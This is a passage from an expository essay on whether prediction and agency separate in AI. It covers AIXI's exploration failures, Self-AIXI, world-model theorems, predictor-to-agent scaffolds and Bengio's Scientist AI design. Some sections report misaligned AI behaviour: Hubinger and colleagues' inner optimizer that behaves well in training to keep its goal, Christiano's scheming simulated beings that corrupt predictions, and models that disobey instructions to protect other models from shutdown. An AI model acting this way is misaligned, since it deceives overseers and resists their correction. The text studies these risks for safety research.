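But AIXI doesn't always explore enough. Leike and Hutter explain that it learns to predict the rewards from its own behavior, but generally not the rewards from actions it doesn't take. In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that in some computable environments AIXI never comes to perform as well as possible, even on average in the long run. He did this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau adds that this behavior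 is "still the most rational one". If an agent expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain from the information, it has no reason to explore, even if that expectation is wrong.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can keep an agent from ever testing a false belief. Suppose an agent's prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally until the agent pulls a certain red lever, after which it never gives reward again. Until the agent pulls the lever, this world and the ordinary one produce the same observations, so no evidence can change the odds between them. The agent could learn that its belief is false only by pulling the lever, which it avoids because it expects to lose all future reward.

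Their theorem applies to any routine a computer can follow, such as "always rest". They construct a universal prior under which departing from the routine probably leads to "hell", meaning a reward of 0 forever on a scale from 0 to 1. If hell has a weight of 10/11, the expected reward for departing is at most 1/11, even if departing would bring the maximum reward in every other world. AIXI therefore follows the routine as long as the expected reward for doing so is higher than 1/11.

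The effect can even make AIXI predict badly. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly guessed bit, a bad prior can make AIXI expect severe punishment if it departs from a routine that gets every third bit right. AIXI then gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. If it plans just one round ahead, it becomes "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it" and succeeds, so the bad belief causes the failure through long-term planning.

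A bias of this kind can be small in bits. If the protected routine's expected reward only has to exceed 1/1000, the machine that produces the bias needs to make ordinary programs just ten bits longer. That would raise the limit on mistakes by about ten for Solomonoff's predictor, but AIXI might follow the routine for the rest of its lifetime. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice of machine to matter little for the scores of highly intelligent systems. However, Leike and Hutter prove that on a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

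One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one, and they describe a serious attempt to find one as unsuccessful. They would rather add a drive to explore, as designers of knowledge-seeking agents do. However, one such design has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that agents guaranteed to become optimal in every environment also die with certainty.

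A hospital controller that never tries a night without nurses has never tested its belief about what would happen, and it shouldn't. An agent's goal affects what it knows by influencing which data it collects, even though the goal never enters the mixture. A predictor that gets its data from elsewhere doesn't have this problem, but it depends on whoever chose the data.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

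AIXI replans its whole future in every cycle. Catt and colleagues consider this wasteful, and their Self-AIXI replaces most of the planning with prediction. Besides the mixture over environments, Self-AIXI has a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own behavior. For each available action, it calculates the reward expected from taking that action now and then behaving as predicted. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and uses that choice as new data for predicting itself.

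In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, suppose that Self-AIXI starts at the bottom and predicts that it will always rest. Resting now would earn 0.0625 in total. Climbing now and resting ever after would earn about 0.266, with 1/4 from the slide down and 1/64 from the later rests. So it climbs, contrary to its prediction. After several climbs, it starts to predict more climbing. An agent that expected from the start to climb at every opportunity would calculate the full 0.333.

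Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those in its mixture. Another is a condition on how it values actions it rarely takes, which they find plausible but don't prove. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) deals with the first by using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Catt and colleagues also compared approximations of the two agents that a computer can run. Self-AIXI's approximation did better than AIXI's in three environments and equally well in two.

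Self-AIXI relies almost entirely on prediction, but it still performs one maximization. Without that step, the agent at the bottom of the slide would predict that it will rest and then do so, confirming its prediction. Catt and colleagues think language models would be good predictors for an agent like Self-AIXI.

Self-AIXI's knowledge is harder to reuse for another goal. If the designers changed the reward, the mixture over environments would still be valid, but the mixture over policies would keep predicting behavior that suited the old reward until it had enough data from after the change.

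*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) goes further and removes the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, predicts only its total reward over a fixed number of future steps, rounded down to a multiple of 0.1, for example. Because its predictions are all about one particular reward, a designer couldn't give it the opposite goal, such as darkness, and keep what it had learned about the lever. AIXI's clean separation of prediction from goals is therefore a feature of its design, and other universal agents can lack it.

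### One model for the agent and the world

AIXI's programs describe only the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hypotheses called "universes", each of which covers both the agent's behavior and everything around it. A single mixture over these universes predicts the agent's next action as well as its next observation, so what the agent learns about itself can change its predictions about the environment, and vice versa. This can't happen in Self-AIXI, which keeps the two sets of predictions in separate mixtures.

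Suppose two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both refuse they get 1 each. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed will refuse, because refusing gives it a higher payoff whatever the copy does. An agent with a model of the whole universe can infer that the copy will probably choose as it does. It then predicts a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it refuses, so it cooperates.

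Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that is evidence for the best outcome, even if the action doesn't cause that outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and it recommends refusing to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it fits today's large models, which also learn conditional probabilities over mixed sequences of actions and observations.

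Even here, the goal is separate from the predictor. The agent ignores the mixture's forecast of its own action and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. The world model is less independent of the agent, however, because considering an action now changes the agent's beliefs about other parts of the world. The mixture must also assign every possible action a nonzero probability at every point. If it assigned zero probability to the agent pulling the lever, it could not be used to predict what would happen after a pull.

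### The claim that universal agents seek control

In all these designs, the goal comes from outside the agent. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a universal agent also has its own drive toward states that give it more control. If they were right, an agent with the highest level of general intelligence would have a goal that nobody gave it.

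Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what happens next. An agent has 0 bits of empowerment if every action has the same result, and 2 bits if it can choose among four doors that lead to four distinguishable rooms. "Variational" means that the agent uses an estimate of this quantity, because the exact value is usually too hard to calculate.

Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI and add a term for the gap between how the agent predicts it will act and the best policy. They show that an estimate of the agent's empowerment equals its true empowerment minus this gap. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero, which makes the estimate as large as possible. They conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment and would therefore seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward.

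The conclusion doesn't follow, because closing the gap makes the estimate accurate but doesn't give the agent more options. If the agent in the room with four doors has a gap of 0.5 bits, learning raises the estimate from 1.5 to 2 bits, but the room still has four doors. An agent whose reward came from staying in the locked room would also learn to predict itself perfectly, and its empowerment would remain zero.

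The term is also optional, since setting its strength to zero gives back the original Self-AIXI. The drive would therefore come from a designer's choice, not from universal intelligence. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and Orseau's results conflict with their remark that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment it considers possible. Without the term, an agent might still seek control because control helps it earn reward, but that behavior would be a consequence of having the reward.

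### What unlimited computation leaves out

AIXI is even harder to compute than Hutter first thought. In 2012 he described it as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI isn't limit-computable, although versions arbitrarily close to optimal are. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), brute-force approximations don't help much in practice because steady gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

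Solomonoff's bound applies to an idealized system, but it still refutes the claim that a system must, in principle, act or want something to learn to predict an unknown source. Roli and colleagues could reply that the bound assumes a world that some program can describe, and they doubt that organisms live in such a world. Some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture may also simulate agents, so even this predictor might not be entirely free of goals.

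Idealized systems can't show whether systems with limited computation will keep prediction and planning separate. With unlimited computation, an agent can plan from scratch in every cycle, so it never has to store conclusions that suit only one goal. Real systems store such conclusions to save computation. Catt and colleagues give the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program for board games and video games, which trains a network to predict the good actions its search has found. The network then contains the results of planning for one goal. The hospital's rule about opening a second triage desk is similar, since it shortens queues but may be wrong if the goal is to save overtime.

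A system with limited computing power also has to choose what to predict. Solomonoff's mixture predicts every detail of its data, but a limited controller would do better to use its computing power to predict whatever affects its target. Its world model could then lack the facts it would need to pursue a different goal.

Engineers can keep prediction and planning separate, at least on a small scale. The AIXI approximation that Catt and colleagues tested used one standard algorithm for prediction and another for search. In a language model trained further with reinforcement learning, one network does both, and no equation shows which of its parameters hold the knowledge and which hold the goal.

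## How far predictors contain agents, and agents contain predictors

Even when one network both predicts and acts as an agent, we can ask whether either ability requires the other. Researchers have proved that a capable agent must contain a predictor, given certain assumptions. The claim that a capable predictor must contain an agent rests on arguments and partial evidence.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for several things, including video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. The main theorem about agents uses the term narrowly to mean an estimate of the probability of each next state, given any current state and action.

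### A world model in the agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can come from reacting to it directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model.

Their agent takes a goal and everything that has happened so far as input. The goal might be to reach several states in a certain order, or to complete any one of several such sequences. The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

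The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and an outsider wants to learn this figure by watching the agent. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. Both involve pressing the button ten times, but in one the door must open at most k times, and in the other it must open more than k times. Each option requires a different first move, so that move reveals which one the agent has picked.

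When k is 2, the chance of "at most 2" is 38%, so a perfect agent picks "more than 2". When k is 3, the chance of "at most 3" is 65%, so it switches. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 30%. If P is the true probability, the general bound is:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but for goals with 10,001 subgoals the error is still at most about 0.02. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it sometimes achieves very long goals.

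The exception is an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. If it has to choose between two doors that might lead straight to a hospital ward, it only needs to know which is more likely to. Someone who sees it choose the left door can't tell whether the left and right doors lead there 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent put no useful limits on any of the probabilities.

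They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The goals in the proof are in effect bets on how often something will happen, such as a door opening at most three times out of ten. Nobody wants that outcome, and the theorem would not apply to an agent that was good at every useful goal but bad at such bets. However, the proof needs only n of these goals, and Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would probably work too.

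In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) uses simpler bets, such as whether the door will open on r presses in a row or stay shut on s presses in a row. He also extends the original result to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state, provided δ is below 1/2. Without that limit, an agent could flip a coin between the two options and reveal nothing.

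The extended theorem holds even for an agent that can't observe anything. After the first move, the best policy in the proof acts at random until the bet is settled, and the agent may win without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent also had to be quick. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the odds, which is less than most people mean by understanding the world. Richens and colleagues similarly say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

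### Causes, and the missing converse

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved a related theorem about changing environments instead of changing goals. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To keep judging their risks well without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

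The theorem generalizes this to a large set of interventions, which are changes made to a variable from outside. If an agent chooses well after all of them, its choices almost always determine the causal model. They determine it exactly if the agent is perfect. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the error in the model grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of perfect performance. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which intervention has occurred and that its decision doesn't affect the environment. The "agent" can therefore be a program that only labels patients as high or low risk, so the theorem applies to robust predictors as much as to agents.

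Neither theorem shows that a system with a world model pursues goals. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any given objective, but somebody has to supply the objective and carry out the calculation. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also doesn't show that capable agents set their own goals, because its agent gets each goal from outside.

### Turning a text predictor into an agent

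Engineers can make a text predictor act without changing the model. In the hospital, a scaffold would do the following:

1. It writes the goal at the top of a document: "Keep the average wait under two hours."
2. It adds the latest queue figures and the words "Next action:".
3. The model predicts how the document continues, perhaps with "Open the second triage desk."
4. The scaffold sends this instruction to the hospital's software.
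5. It adds the result to the document and goes back to step 2.

The model predicts text at every step. The loop works because, in the documents the model learned from, people who state a goal usually go on to pursue it. But the model predicts what a typical writer would do next, which may include that writer's mistakes.

One remedy is to have the model predict the actions that accompany success. *Decision Transformer* (Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model on recordings of games and simulated robots. Before each action, the recording gives the total reward the player earned from then on. To use the model, the user enters a high total and the model predicts an action to match. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from that total. Although the model learns only to predict recorded actions, it matched or beat standard methods of learning from recordings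 on several tests.

This can confuse skill with luck. Suppose one action always earns 5, and another earns 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the recordings who earned 10 took the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble too and earn 1 on average. A planner would compare the averages and choose the action that earns 5.

### When a predictor believes its own guesses

*Shaking the Foundations* (Pedro Ortega and colleagues, 2021) describes another error, in which a predictor that acts treats its own output as evidence about the world.

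For example, suppose 30% of patients with a certain cough have pneumonia. Doctors who have seen the X-rays give antibiotics to the patients with pneumonia and to nobody else, but their notes leave out the X-rays. For a new patient with this cough, a model trained on the notes gives "antibiotics" a probability of 30%. Suppose it picks "antibiotics" at random and the hospital gives the drug. In the notes, everyone who got antibiotics had pneumonia, so the model now predicts pneumonia with certainty. The true chance is still 30%, because the model's random choice gave it no new information about the patient.

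Ortega and colleagues correct this error by treating the model's actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, the mistaken model uses P(pneumonia | antibiotics), which is 1. It should use P(pneumonia | do(antibiotics)), which stays at 0.3. Here "do" means that someone set the treatment without regard to its usual causes. Later observations still count as evidence, so a clear X-ray should lower the estimate. AIXI avoids the error because its programs take actions as inputs and don't model their causes.

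A model can learn this distinction if its teacher responds to the model's own actions. For example, after the model prescribes antibiotics, the teacher shows what an expert would have done instead, and the model learns from the difference. Recordings of experts don't provide such corrections. So even a very good predictor of what doctors write may need these corrections, as well as a loop, to become a reliable doctor.

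### Where a goal might be inside a predictor

In the hospital loop, the goal is written at the top of the document. People have suggested three ways a predictor might contain goals that nobody deliberately put there.

The least mysterious way a predictor can contain an agent is by simulating characters who have goals. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern what happens to a person without sharing that person's aims. To continue a story about a thief, the model has to predict what the thief would do. It can also write both sides of a negotiation, which suggests that it doesn't want either side to win.

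There is good evidence that models can write as many different characters. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared pretrained models with versions trained further on human preferences and found signs that this training narrows the range. After it, a model's answers to the same prompt often shared long passages in the same order. When continuing its own text, the model gave the most likely next word or word fragment an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for pretrained models.

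A character's goal normally lasts only as long as the text that prompts it, but a scaffold can keep that text in the model's context for months. If the character is a schemer and the scaffold carries out its plans, it makes little practical difference that the model was only predicting what a schemer would do.

A trained model may also contain an inner optimizer, a search process that pursues some goal although nobody programmed it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could happen. Training searches for parameters that give good results. If the task is varied enough, the best parameters may implement a search of their own, because one general search procedure takes less space than a separate rule for each case.

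The inner search may have a different goal from the one the developers trained for. If the exit of every training maze is red, a model that looks for red things does as well as one that looks for exits, and nobody can tell the two models apart until they meet a maze with a green exit. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more dangerous case, in which the inner optimizer understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its goal.

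The evidence for inner search is stronger than the evidence for inner goals. Richens and colleagues cite studies by Hou and colleagues (2023) and Bush and colleagues (2025) that suggest some systems learn to plan without a built-in planner. Li and colleagues trained a simple program to predict, from a model's internal activity, which words the model would produce up to three steps later. The predictions were more accurate for the models with preference training. They regard this as a kind of thinking ahead, but also note that these models produce more predictable text.

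The evidence is weaker still for a model trained only to predict. Richens and Everitt describe a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal picture of the board, and when researchers altered that picture, the network's predictions changed to match. This is evidence of a world model, but the network was only predicting legal moves, not playing to win. LawZero aims to rule out inner optimizers with Scientist AI, its design for a general predictor without goals.

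Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every program that fits the data. Paul Christiano (2016) argues in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* that some of these programs simulate whole universes, and that intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could realize that somebody elsewhere is using the predictor to make important decisions. They could then make part of their universe produce a string that matches that person's data until a false prediction would serve their goals, and then departs from it.

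Christiano thinks these programs could have a lot of weight. A program for the true source has to describe our universe and pick out our data from everything else in it, which may take many bits. A program that simulates the schemers has to describe only their universe and a simple rule for reading the string, because the schemers work out for themselves which data to imitate.

Solomonoff's bound still applies, so the predictor can't make such errors forever. But the bound only limits the number of mistakes, and a single one could be disastrous if someone relied on it at a critical moment. There is no experimental evidence for this argument and there may never be any, since no computer can run the predictor. Real models also don't have nearly enough computing power to simulate a universe with inhabitants, so we can learn little about them from this argument.

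### Training one skill and testing the other

Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 and OLMo, language models from 2023 and 2024, on nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, news and conversations with chatbots. The versions with preference training predicted the text worse than the original models, even on the chatbot conversations. They were still worse after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on each collection. If prediction and action were one skill, training a model in either should have improved both.

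Li and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may be fundamental, because an agent has to make its own future predictable to carry out a long plan, while a predictor has to remain uncertain wherever the world is uncertain. But their agents were chatbots that had lost the ability to imitate arbitrary documents, which is different from the ability to predict the effects of an action. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns only the effects of actions.

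*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes models that predict those effects directly. Given an agent's action, such as a terminal command or a tap on a phone screen, they predict what the computer will show next. The team trained them on more than ten million recorded interactions. On the team's own test, which scores predictions from 0 to 100, the smaller model rose from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger from 54.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4, the best competing model, scored 58.3.

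The team then used the larger model to simulate office and coding tasks for a separate agent. After reinforcement learning on these tasks, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When the team repeated the training with a general-purpose model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, which suggests that the quality of the predictions mattered.

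But accurate simulation wasn't always enough. In one set of tasks that required software tools, ordinary simulated practice lowered the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. When the team told the simulator to add difficulties such as errors and incomplete results, the score rose to 36.1. In all these experiments, the agent practiced in the predictor's simulations, but its goals came from the tasks and rewards.

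*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports that teaching a model to predict before training it to act improved its results on seven tests. Such gains could come from better predictions or from some other effect of the extra training. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using other methods of training agents to predict.

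In their main experiment, a small language model read about an action in a simulated household and predicted what would happen next. One version earned a reward for matching the true result, and another for matching a real observation from the wrong situation. A third got its rewards by coin flip, whatever it wrote. Che and colleagues then gave each version household tasks, such as heating an apple and throwing it away, with a list of the possible actions at each step. They also repeated the tests without the list:

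| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | The same, without a list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 1.1% |
| True results | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 52.9% |
| Wrong results | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 70.8% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 74.1% |

Training on the wrong results made the model a much worse predictor than it was at the start, but still tripled its success per attempt. Training on true results gave a small further advantage when the model could choose from a list. Without the list, the model trained on true results solved the fewest tasks of the three trained versions.

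All three versions made fewer invalid moves and got stuck in loops much less often. With the list, loops fell from 25% of steps before training to between 2% and 3% afterwards. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better habits of acting, which don't require better knowledge of what the actions do. In a test on websites, coin-flip training raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%.

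These experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In a second simulated world, where the tasks involved science, every version succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, so that comparison provides little evidence. Che and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study of Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which models that had learned to represent the cube more accurately gained more from later training to solve it.

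The audit doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues either. A model that fails at most household tasks is far from a general agent, and it can improve a great deal by avoiding loops and invalid moves. Once an agent stops making these mistakes, it may have to learn what its actions do before it can improve further. This may happen sooner with a Rubik's cube than with household tasks, because almost every move of the cube is valid and the difficulty lies in knowing where it leads.

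## Scientist AI, a design for a general predictor without goals

Language models learn from text written by people with goals, and developers then usually train them to give answers that people approve of. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won a 2018 Turing Award, thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose. He is scientific director of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit developing Scientist AI, a design for a broadly knowledgeable system that pursues no goals.

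### The three parts of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, all of which come in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. By this definition, even a highly intelligent person has no affordances if locked-in syndrome leaves them unable to move. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

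Scientist AI's designers argue that a system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most dangers of this kind. Their design keeps the intelligence but removes goal-directedness. It also restricts the system's affordances by letting it output only probabilities. Either change should be enough, but the designers make both as a precaution.

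The Scientist AI proposal defines goal-directedness broadly. A program that learns to estimate the probability of pneumonia from X-rays has no preference between "pneumonia" and "healthy". If its developers artificially give one of those answers twice the weight, the program has a preference by this definition, even though it still doesn't choose answers for their effects.

The design is mainly meant to avoid "implicit agency", goal-directed behavior that the designers didn't specify and may not be able to detect from the system's answers. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of models that disobey instructions to protect other models from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by reinforcement learning, because it isn't clear how it would help the model. People do protect others like themselves, so models may have picked up the behavior by learning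 to imitate human text. But finished models have usually been trained both by imitation and by reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the behavior alone which one caused it.

### One medical claim, step by step

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system would work. To illustrate the pipeline with an invented example, suppose a pharmacy writes in its newsletter that a new drug shortens flu by two days.

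Software first rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false. For example, it records that the newsletter said in March 2026 that the drug shortens flu by two days. Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act, and the record is true whether or not the drug works. The software states only direct measurements, the output of computations and proven statements as plain facts, such as "Patient 17 had a temperature of 38.4°C on day three." It records scientific theories as things people have said.

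A component called the Explainer then proposes hidden causes for the newsletter's claim. One of these must be the claimed fact itself, "The drug shortens flu by two days", since people often say things because they are true. The Explainer can add others, such as "The manufacturer paid for the newsletter."

The Predictor, a neural network, estimates how probable these causes are. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, written P₀(· | D). P₀ is a set of starting probabilities that favors short explanations, and D is the fixed dataset. Suppose that, before counting the newsletter, there is a 50% chance that the drug works and a separate 50% chance that the manufacturer paid. An independent newsletter would praise the drug 90% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A paid one would praise it 90% of the time either way. Bayes' rule then gives:

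| | Probability, given the praise | Chance that the drug works in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer paid | 60% | 50% |
| Manufacturer didn't pay | 40% | 75% |

The Predictor's answer is the weighted average, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60%. If a hundred websites copy the newsletter, the answer should stay at 60%, because the copying explains the websites' claims. A model that only imitated text might become more likely to repeat the claim. Suppose the dataset also contains trial measurements that are six times as likely if the drug doesn't work. The odds then fall from 3:2 to 1:4, so the answer falls to 20%.

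Ordinary code, called the scaffold, controls whether a patient who asks about the drug gets this answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability p of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the harm is a serious poisoning. Answering the patient might raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.11%, which increases the log-odds by about 0.1, so the scaffold answers. If someone asks for a fatal dose and an answer would raise the probability from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds increase by about 2.3, so the scaffold does not answer.

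This rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues write that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Medicine has many such situations, as when a doctor in an emergency needs to know the highest safe dose.

### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose one version of the Predictor gives the flu drug a 20% chance of working and another gives it 70%, and patients prefer the more hopeful answer. Reinforcement learning from patients' ratings would favor the 70% version, whereas Scientist AI's training would favor the 20% version because its estimate is closer to the posterior.

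Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor because of the effects its answers would have once people used them. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. It treats its own published answers as outside interventions, as Ortega and colleagues recommended. If developers later observe the effects, they can add them to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

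The rule even excludes rewards for accurate predictions about the future. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system with such a reward could improve its score by making the world easier to predict. A hospital would also break the rule if it tried five versions of a system and kept the one whose answers led to the most recoveries. Companies might find the rule hard to accept, since they usually want to keep whichever version works best for customers.

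Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariant training mathematically. Possible futures can be relabeled in a way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, for example by swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. The training must treat a predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike.

In one of their examples, slightly simplified, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each round, and the published forecast sets the odds of each move, within limits. A predictor could steer the marker toward +5 by forecasting "right" whenever it is below 5 and "left" whenever it is above. Swapping left and right turns this into a predictor that steers toward −5, so the definition rules out training that favors +5 over −5. But a predictor that steers toward 0 is unchanged by the swap, so the definition doesn't rule out training that favors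 it. Bengio and colleagues also leave open exactly how this definition relates to the plain rule against selecting for consequences.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because its result depends partly on chance, including the random parameters it starts from. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail (the scaffold's check for harm) would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering.

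They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

After training, the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R. The overall probability of getting a dangerous predictor is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to land in each band. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the overall probability is also at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

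So the bound is reassuring only if C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each user. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments as safe. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

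They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. In practice, a single false belief, such as "flattery never hurts anyone," could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share could then be as high as 1%.

Their appendix uses geometry instead. Suppose a predictor's errors on d = 10,000 questions form a random direction in a space with 10,000 dimensions, and 100 of the questions matter for the harm. On average, these account for 1% of the total squared error. If the harm requires them to account for at least 10%, the probability is at most exp(−(d/2) × D), where

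D = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.144

That comes to less than 10^(−313). But real networks don't make errors in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely with little change in loss.

They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points toward harm. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between being dangerous and something training responds to. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, but researchers could search narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim even if it found none.

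The case for the design therefore combines proofs with much less certain premises:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The posterior itself is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proof, given that C is finite |
| Confident errors become rare with enough training | Proof, assuming that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask |
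| The best explanations of what people say usually include facts about the world | Informal argument |
| Statements in the factual form keep their intended meaning | Informal argument |
| R and C are small | Informal argument |
| The guardrail would be safe enough if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly | Assumption that developers must check for each use |

The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, not by what is true. If nothing in the data suggests that the flu drug damages the liver, even a perfect Predictor could rate the drug as low-risk, and the Predictor wouldn't count as dangerous under the definition.

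The posterior resembles Solomonoff's mixture, so it might also give weight to explanations that involve scheming beings, as Christiano feared. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest posterior can include such explanations without the predictor adopting the schemers' goals, and that it would assign a high probability to the harms the schemers cause, which would make the guardrail stricter. Their reply works if the explanation describes the schemers' plans openly. It may not work for Christiano's schemers, who would choose the predictions themselves and could make the harm look unlikely.

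### Unfinished parts of the design

Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting step must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm. The distinction between claims and facts can be hard to apply. For example, they would write observations from medical studies as facts, although whoever entered the results could have invented them. Wiblin suggested using existing language models, with some human oversight, to label who said what and draft a list of verified facts, and Bengio agreed that this was the plan. But Bengio doubts the honesty of those models, and they might introduce errors into the rewritten text.

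The design also only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it has worked out internally instead of what a person would say. The Explainer writes hidden causes as sentences, so users can ask the Predictor about any of them. But the network could contain information that no sentence expresses. Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimizer might use this information to give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, and they rely on the bound to make this unlikely.

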